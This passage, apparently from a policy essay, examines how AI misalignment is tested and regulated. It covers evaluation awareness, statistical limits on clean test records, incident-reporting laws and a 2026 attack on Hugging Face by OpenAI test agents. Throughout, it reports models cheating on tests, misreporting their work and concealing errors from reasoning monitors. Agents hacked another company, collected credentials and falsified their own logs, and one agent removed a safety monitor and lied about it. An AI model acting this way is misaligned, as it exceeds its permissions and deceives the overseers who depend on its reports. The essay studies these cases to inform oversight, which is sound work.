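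Fable 5.2 may be an example. peralice found that it rarely cheated on most planted traps, while Opus 5.5 fell for them about three times as often. Yet Fable misdescribed its own solutions, and it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus. Fable may have learned to recognize traps, or Anthropic may have stopped one kind of cheating but not yet the others.

The best check is a test that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. OpenAI wrote two of its tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, a safety monitor refuses to let the model take an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, on respecting warnings, Sol ignored the spirit of the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is decent evidence that the training had effects beyond the tasks it used. But we can't tell from these results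 whether Astra has become more careful in general or better at recognising situations in which people expect care.

### Better scores and less visible reasoning

OpenAI's results for Astra are uncomfortable because they improved on alignment and got worse on monitorability at the same time.

| Measure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces, without the approval policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
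| Follows instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning, in medium-length reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate errors caught by a monitor of its reasoning, when told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The third row matters because monitoring a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A model that can write anything in its reasoning and still get the right answer can give a misleading account. In ordinary tests, Astra also wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Learning that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write less.

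OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a harmful task that requires a lot of written thought should still be visible. Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. An agent that steals money, for instance, has to move it at some point, and such a monitor can see the payment. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never got past a purpose-built monitor of this kind, though it sometimes avoided the most urgent alerts from the system the company actually uses.

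Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI's working monitor caught almost none of it in either model on the multiple-choice test. False reports by an office agent fall in between. A monitor with the full log can detect that Agent A never ran a check, but it may not be able to determine whether a plausible reason for a payment was the real one.

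It isn't clear why monitorability fell. Astra uses a new architecture, and Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the same approach further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the change in how well Astra controls its reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. If that is the cause, the problem will probably get worse with more capable models, whatever their architecture. OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in its monitoring after a few more declines like this, and has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds another way to show that a model is aligned. Later proposals would make monitorability a condition of further progress.

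### What a thousand clean trials leave open

Even if a model never recognised a test, a clean record would prove less than it seems to. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

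After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%. An agent that acts a million times could misbehave up to 3,000 times without contradicting its test record. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a million actions.

Astra's 20,000 runs without a failure in Apollo's test give an upper bound of 0.015% on its failure rate. In the version of the task that didn't spell out the harm, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, more than ten times that bound. Both figures can be right because the bound applies only to the situation Apollo tested.

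The formula also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet. If the testers instead ran ten scenarios 100 times each, the 1,000 trials would reveal a lot about those ten scenarios but could be worth as little as ten trials as evidence about new ones. The exact bound for ten trials is about 26%. And if an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, trials that it recognises as tests can't bound how often it misbehaves the rest of the time, however many there are.

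### What a flag and a pass mean

Suppose a test catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. These figures are invented, and optimistic for a test of what a model aims at. What a result means depends on how common misalignment is among the models tested. The table shows the results for 10,000 hypothetical models.

| | 1% misaligned | 20% misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that the test flags | 90 | 1,800 |
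| Sound models that the test flags | 495 | 400 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 10 | 200 |
| Sound models that pass | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| **Chance that a flagged model is misaligned** | **15%** | **82%** |
| **Chance that a model that passes is misaligned** | **0.1%** | **2.6%** |

If misalignment is rare, most flags are false alarms. Souly and colleagues saw something like this when they tested four models for sabotage of safety research. People reviewed a sample of the runs that an automated grader had flagged, and every flag in the sample was a mistake. OpenAI has had a similar experience with its highest severity level.

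A rule that banned every flagged model would then mostly ban sound ones, so it would make more sense to require a closer look at flagged models. If 1% of models are misaligned, a model flagged once has a 15% chance of being misaligned, and a second flag from an equally accurate test with independent errors would raise that chance to 77%. In practice, two tests of the same model will share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

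A pass is strong evidence in the table because the test is assumed to catch 90% of misaligned models. Suppose instead that models recognise the test so often that it catches only 30%, while still wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. If 20% of models are misaligned, a flagged model has a 60% chance of being misaligned, which is still a good reason to investigate. A pass lowers the chance only from 20% to 16%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

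Evaluation awareness of the usual kind therefore weakens passes as evidence much more than it weakens flags. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that flags can be unreliable too, because a test that confuses models will make sound ones look bad. But a developer can examine a flagged run, reproduce it and ask whether the same thing would happen with real tools, which it can't do for misbehaviour that a model didn't show.

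This suggests that an observed, unexplained deception is enough evidence to trigger a rule requiring the developer to stop and investigate. Tests can't yet support a rule that declares a capable model's aims sound and drops the safeguards because its record is clean.

### Whether capability tests do better

Capability tests have some of the same weaknesses, and their results can be just as hard to act on. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, an essay about a draft of the European Code, gives an example. If 6 of 100 copies of a model can order the parts for a dangerous device, should the developer pause? What if 60 can? The essay also argued that the one test for deception then available wouldn't give a company conclusive enough evidence to stop training.

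OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more capability. Adjusting a score upward to allow for this sometimes changes the result. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a guide, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%.

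A model can also make both kinds of test unreliable by deliberately underperforming. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a system can conceal its capabilities.

Still, testers have better remedies when they are measuring ability than when they are measuring aims. They can train a copy of the model on the dangerous task, and if it succeeds they have found the ability, even if the model was reluctant before. But training a copy to be honest or dishonest changes what a test of aims is supposed to measure. Testers of ability can also make a cautious assumption, as OpenAI did with the refusals. The equivalent for aims would be to ignore every good result from a run in which the model suspected a test, which for Astra at its highest setting would mean discarding up to half of Apollo's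 samples.

These remedies are a good reason to keep capability thresholds, but they do little to justify ignoring unexplained deception. A developer who has seen a model deceive people doesn't need a test of the model's aims to know that it did.

### What testing could establish about the three agents

Agent A is the easiest to investigate. It has only basic situational awareness and is bad at hiding things, so it probably behaves in tests much as it does in use. Its developer might find out within a few weeks, by varying the tasks, rewards and instructions, that A lies mainly when a check takes too long. The developer could then retrain A and try it on new tasks. If A didn't lie on those, that would be some evidence that the retraining had worked.

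The developer would learn much less about Agent B from the same programme. If B stopped lying in the tests, it might have become honest or it might have learned to recognise them. Monitoring its payments would be more useful than running another thousand trials. A firm with a few million dollars in revenue would have the same difficulty with Agent C. It may have nobody who can study a model's internals, and it can't easily pay for 20,000 runs of a task that takes weeks.

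The case for trusting B's clean twin is weaker than it has seemed so far. The twin has B's stealth and situational awareness, so its spotless record could come from a sound model or from a misaligned one that knew when to behave. Although the developer has a specific reason to doubt B and only a general reason to doubt the twin, the twin probably needs a monitor on its payments if B does.

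## Duties that begin when a model misbehaves

Some legal duties begin when a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its developer. Most are duties to report an incident, and legislators have defined incidents narrowly. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and California decided that its AI safety law didn't require a report.

### California's critical safety incidents

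Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm;
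- people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Only the deception clause applies when nobody has been hurt, and it has two further conditions. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. It must also show "materially increased" catastrophic risk, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

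The exception for evaluations makes sense because a model that misbehaves in a test designed to elicit misbehavior has harmed no one, and the test has worked. A developer that had to report every such result might run fewer of these tests. A harder case is a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as how fast it can process invoices. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover that.

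The catastrophic-risk condition makes a rule that seems to be about conduct depend on capability too, because a model's lie shows an increased risk of a billion-dollar loss only if the model could plausibly help cause one. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes an agent's lie to a customer about a payment unless the lie also helps the agent get around the developer's controls.

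According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments narrowed the law by adding the words "death or bodily injury" to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without those words, losing control of a frontier model would have triggered duties under the law even if no one was hurt.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that break the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

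California requires little beyond the report. A large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to these incidents, so it has to follow its own plan. But the law doesn't require it to pause the model, find the cause or let anyone else investigate. The Office of Emergency Services publishes an anonymised, combined summary each year, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

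### Incident reports in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes its definitions almost word for word from California's law, so mostly the same events should count as incidents from January 2027. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described it as requiring developers to report a potential risk of serious harm even before an incident happened.

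The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must track such incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues sets reporting deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

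| Rule | What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| European Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
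| European Code | Death | 10 days |
| European Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European list of serious incidents doesn't include deception alone, so a model could lie to its developer for months without causing one, provided the lies did no serious harm. But the harm that qualifies can be far smaller than in California.

After an incident, the Code also requires the developer to update its report at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. The report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. A serious incident or near miss can also give the developer grounds to repeat its risk assessment, if it suggests that the risks are materially greater than the developer thought. An incident doesn't automatically take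 the model off the market.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure what the models could do at their best, it ran them without many of the safeguards it puts on released models. The model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls IM1, was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

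OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

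In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken in to steal its solutions. In August, three outside investigators reached a somewhat different conclusion. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked.

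Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They could get the right answers by a shortcut, but they believed that the scorer would also check their methods. So they looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the agents would have gained nothing even if their plan had worked.

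Not every agent had this narrow, mundane motive. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. One agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and stopped, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information, though they didn't think the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. They had far more evidence than most developers will have about a suspicious model, but they could still say only what the attack "seemed" to be for. A duty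 that began only once somebody had established a model's motive would therefore begin very late, if at all.

### Which rules the attack set off

California told reporters that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident are easy to rule out, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and nothing suggests a loss near $1 billion.

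It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. The agents extensively researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they checked. Developers rely on such records to monitor their models. But these agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

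The remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, requires a materially greater chance of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current abilities make loss of control possible. This suggests an increased risk but doesn't show that those harms became materially more likely. The state's answer is therefore defensible under the current wording, which is a good reason to think the wording is too narrow.

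Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, drew a similar conclusion. He told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake two years earlier by vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill. Eight members of Congress from California had opposed that bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

Europe's rules arguably did apply, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also reproduced part of the attack and copied private test data into a public dataset. IM1 itself probably didn't trigger the rules, since the AI Act excludes research models. If the Sol agents' actions were a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it made the connection. OpenAI could reply that the Act's own definition requires one of the harms it lists, and that copying test data isn't serious harm to property. The Commission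 couldn't yet have fined the company in any case, because its enforcement powers began in August.

Several critics quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) argued that the attack also showed IM1 had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, which under the company's framework should have halted further development. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported this. But he conceded that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws the agents used were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but by calling Astra its first Critical model that September, it implied that IM1 hadn't reached the threshold.

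Johnson also returned to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. He pointed out that the models in the July attack had worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer use the same defence.

Everyone involved agreed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The argument was about what level of ability the break-in showed, which depended on a phrase about severity. A company rule triggered by unauthorised access to someone else's computers would have applied regardless of the answer.

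### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention SB 53 as a basis for either claim.

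Much of the complaint concerns how the models behave. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He adds that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The complaint also covers other incidents, including access in June to non-public data from Australian government websites.

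These allegations support a case about the company's conduct. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without enough oversight and misled the public about how safe the testing was. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A model's deceptiveness matters to this case because it makes the company's assurances less true and its precautions less adequate, and nobody has to prove what the model was aiming at to show either.

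California wants a court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of the roughly 80 incidents that OpenAI has reported counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count misleading statements very differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the money.

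OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests, which gives his first point some support. But the problem being widespread is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported in mid-November.

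If the suit succeeds, general law will have been applied to conduct that no AI threshold forbade. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, that it had Critical cyber capability or that anyone was hurt. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to small companies. If the firm behind Agent C advertised the agent as reliably honest, while the firm's own tests showed that the agent gave false reasons for payments, California could in principle sue over the advertisement.

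General law is a poor substitute for a safety rule, though. The complaint came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Developers also can't look up in advance how much monitoring is enough. And a company that promised nothing about its model's honesty would be harder to sue for misleading people, so the law might encourage developers to say less.

### What conduct is good for as a trigger

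Misconduct is easier to establish than a dangerous ability or a hidden aim, as the Hugging Face case shows. Rules triggered by misconduct also distinguish between models that capability rules treat alike, because they impose a duty when an agent breaks into a company but not when an equally capable agent behaves well.

The evidence isn't perfect. An agent that can falsify its own records can hide the conduct that would trigger the rule, and the agents in July were working on that. A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its surroundings. OpenAI later found that ExploitGym agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup it uses in ChatGPT. A developer could fairly argue that misconduct in a stripped-down test is little evidence of how its product behaves. That argument is weaker for our three agents, whose testers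 ran the whole agent with working tools.

A more serious problem is that duties triggered by misconduct start late. OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI connected them to the attack. But the length of the delay depends on which conduct triggers the duties. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. If a law had treated this as a reportable incident with California's 15-day deadline, the state would have had a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

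A report alone might not have changed much. The team's observations didn't reach the people who handled a related security incident in early July, and an official who knew less about the system could easily have missed their significance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how to sort incident information. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports a limited law but warns that reporting could become a formality unless the state analyses what it receives.

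METR wants an independent investigation to follow. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether an agent actively deceived people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Neither California nor New York requires an independent investigation, and the European Code leaves the root-cause analysis to the developer.

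Conduct triggers can also punish the developers who monitor their models most closely. Suppose two companies' models each misbehave 100 times in a year. The first company monitors nearly everything and finds 80 cases, while the second monitors very little and finds five. If a regulator fines them $10,000 for each known case, the first pays $800,000 and the second $50,000.

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and other companies will have noticed that his office knew of them because OpenAI had reported them. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but admit they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions.

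SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it penalises failing to report an incident rather than the incident itself, but a company that never looks for incidents has none to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This suits OpenAI, which already does this monitoring, but it would also remove most of the advantage of not looking.

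### When the three agents would come under these duties

All three agents have deceived their testers. California's rule makes an exception for evaluations, which applies if the testers set up the tasks to tempt the agents into lying. If they were only checking how well the agents did office work, the developer has to ask whether the lies subverted its controls and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

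The developer almost certainly wouldn't have to report Agent A, which hides things badly and isn't very capable. The case for reporting Agent B is stronger, because a false reason for a payment could help it get past the developer's checks, and an agent that can do this unnoticed for weeks might contribute to a very large loss. But the threshold is a loss of $1 billion and Agent B has no weapons or cyber ability, so the developer could probably justify not reporting it.

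The table shows what would happen at two points, assuming the agents are on sale in all the places concerned and New York's law is in force.

| Agent | Deception in testing | A customer loses a large sum to false payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | No report | Report in Europe within 15 days if the harm to property is serious; none in California or New York |
| B | Arguably a report in California and New York; none in Europe | Same as A, unless B also deceived its developer's monitors or the loss exceeded $1 billion |
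| C | No report | No report, unless the European Commission has designated C |

OpenAI's voluntary scheme for reporting misalignment would apply earlier, because an observed instance of misalignment is enough to trigger it. If the three developers adopted it, the deception in testing could prompt an investigation of each agent even if no one had lost money.

The European reporting deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A customer might notice A's clumsy false payments within a month, while B's could go on for a year. A's developer would then have to report first, although B is the more dangerous agent. The developer of B's clean twin would have no such duty, whether the twin was honest or had just never been caught.

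## How to write a rule that doubts about alignment can set off

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the people who tested OpenAI's Astra told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This summary is blunt, but it roughly matches what Apollo concluded from its own tests. No rule attached a consequence to that doubt. Someone drafting such a rule could choose from at least six designs. The italicized sample clauses and their numbers are invented.

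### A limit on measured misbehaviour

The simplest design is a pass mark, like xAI's limit on lying but much stricter:

*A developer may not release an agent unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that it deceives people in fewer than 1% of runs.*

Without the words about confidence, a developer could run 50 tests, see no deception and stop. Fifty clean runs only show that the deception rate is probably below 6%, so under this clause the agent fails for lack of evidence. To pass, it needs about 300 clean runs, or 1,000 runs with at most four deceptions.

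A pass mark is clear. A developer whose agent fails can retrain it and try again, outsiders can check the arithmetic, and nobody has to judge what the agent wants.

But trying again also makes the rule easier to beat. An agent that really deceives people in 1% of runs has about a 3% chance of passing the 1,000-run test by luck. If its developer makes 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. A regulator could deal with this by counting every attempt, but could do much less about an agent like B, which might recognise the test and pass with excellent results.

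### Making the developer show that the risk is acceptable

A legislature could instead reverse the burden of proof once an agent has more than a little autonomy and access:

*Before an agent may spend money without a person's approval, or work unsupervised for more than a day, its developer must satisfy an independent reviewer that the risk of serious harm is acceptably low.*

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues called this approach "affirmative safety" and proposed requiring developers of high-risk systems to present evidence that risks stay below acceptable limits. In 2023, Anthropic expected that making such a case for its most dangerous models would probably require a detailed understanding of their inner workings, which nobody has yet.

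Later in 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues sketched safety cases against scheming. A developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Evidence that the model has good aims could support the case, but the case wouldn't have to depend on it.

Because of Agent B's stealth and situational awareness, its developer can't argue that it is unable to scheme, and would probably have to rely on safeguards. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched how a developer could do this for an agent that might leak a company's data. A red team builds models to steal the data and checks whether the safeguards stop them.

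The same approach works for payments. Suppose testers order B to get 200 false payments past a monitor, and the monitor stops them all. At most about 1.5% of such attempts would succeed. If the first blocked attempt suspends the agent, the expected number of successful thefts before suspension is at most 0.015 / 0.985, or about 0.015. With a cap of €5,000 per payment, the expected loss is at most about €76 per customer. The calculation does not include the probability that B is misaligned or how often it would try to steal.

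It assumes that B tried its hardest in the test and that later attempts would resemble the 200. If B knew of a kind of invoice that the monitor never flags, it could submit one every week. Balesni and colleagues conceded that developers couldn't yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions these arguments need.

The main advantage of reversing the burden of proof is that missing evidence counts against the developer, no matter why it's missing. B's clean twin has to meet the same standard as B, which seems right because a stealthy agent's clean record is weak evidence that it's aligned.

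The most likely failure is that reviewers approve a well-written document. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who warn that companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

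A law can also require a safety framework without setting a safety standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, provides for safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency shutdown power. But according to a first reading in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it has no requirement to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

### Restricting what a doubtful agent may do

Doubt could also reduce an agent's permissions without keeping it off the market:

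*Until a developer has tested an agent for deception and explained any that it found, a person must approve every payment the agent makes.*

A regulator could turn this into a scale on which better evidence earns wider access:

| What the developer can show | Payments | Email to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, or deception that it can't explain | A person approves each one | A person approves each one |
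| No unexplained deception in tests by outsiders | Up to €500 alone, with a monitor | To existing contacts |
| Safeguards that held when testers told the agent to steal | Up to €5,000 alone, with a monitor | Unrestricted |

This is probably the least burdensome way to act on doubt. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a year and each approval takes a minute, the customer spends about 33 hours a year on approvals and still gets most of the agent's work. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes an emerging norm that applies the same idea to who can use a model instead of what the model is permitted to do. Powerful models go through an evaluation period, then to trusted institutions before everyone else.

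Someone who has approved 1,500 correct payments won't read the next one very carefully, and B is good at giving plausible reasons. Developers could mix in false payments and measure how many the approvers catch. The scale has to cover email too, because an agent that can't pay an invoice may still be able to persuade a colleague to pay it. Customers would find the approvals annoying, so the developer has to build them into the product, not just recommend them in the manual.

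### Stopping until someone finds the cause

For an agent that has already lied, a drafter could go further:

*If an agent repeatedly deceives people about matters that affect their decisions, and its developer can't explain why, the developer must stop its use with real money and data until an independent investigator accepts the cause and the fix works on new tasks.*

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Existing incident rules would at most have required a report and an investigation while the agent kept working. Under this clause, the agent would have to stop working on real code if it did this again and nobody could explain why.

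The clause relies on flagged deception, which is stronger evidence about a capable model than a clean record is. It also gives developers a reason to find the cause. At present, Agent A's developer has little to gain from spending a month looking for it.

The word "repeatedly" is there because nearly every model will deceive someone eventually.

Deciding what counts as an explanation is harder. "Training rewarded work that looked finished" would fit almost any lie, so an investigator should ask for an explanation that makes predictions. For example, A's developer might think A lies when a check takes more than ten minutes. If that is right, shortening those checks should end the lies, and lengthening other checks should produce new ones.

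The clause is most likely to fail with an agent like B, because an explanation may never arrive. The suspension would then become a ban that nobody decided on. A drafter could set a limit of, say, 60 days, after which the agent returns to work with a person approving everything it does.

### Monitorability as the condition for further progress

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 concerns whether people can watch a model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman and Brockman endorsed a version of it eight days later. Developers would agree on a limit and stay within it until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. A clause might be:

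*No developer may train a model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 on the agreed text until its monitors catch 95% of the sabotage that testers order its best existing model to attempt.*

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

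*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n*

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity (lower is better) of about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published scores for its models on its own internal code:

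| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Major new abilities, which nobody can name yet |

A developer can follow this number during training, before anyone has turned the model into an agent that could hide its abilities. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it a natural metric for setting limits.

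Pachocki admits four weaknesses. One is that scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, because developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four bytes and its model scores 0.80, while another's average three bytes and its model scores 0.60, both models score 0.20 per byte and predict equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its own model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokens, and the model scored 0.819.

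Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

He also concedes that the measure ignores improvements made after the first stage of training, including reasoning. This may be its worst weakness as a legal limit. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI made great progress in the almost three years between their releases.

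Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the remaining error if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30. The same limit could therefore be close to the lowest possible score or far above it.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that the measure sometimes gives a better score to the less accurate of two models. Suppose two models choose between two options. One is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and it scores 0.50. The other is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident. It scores 0.70, which is worse, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily.

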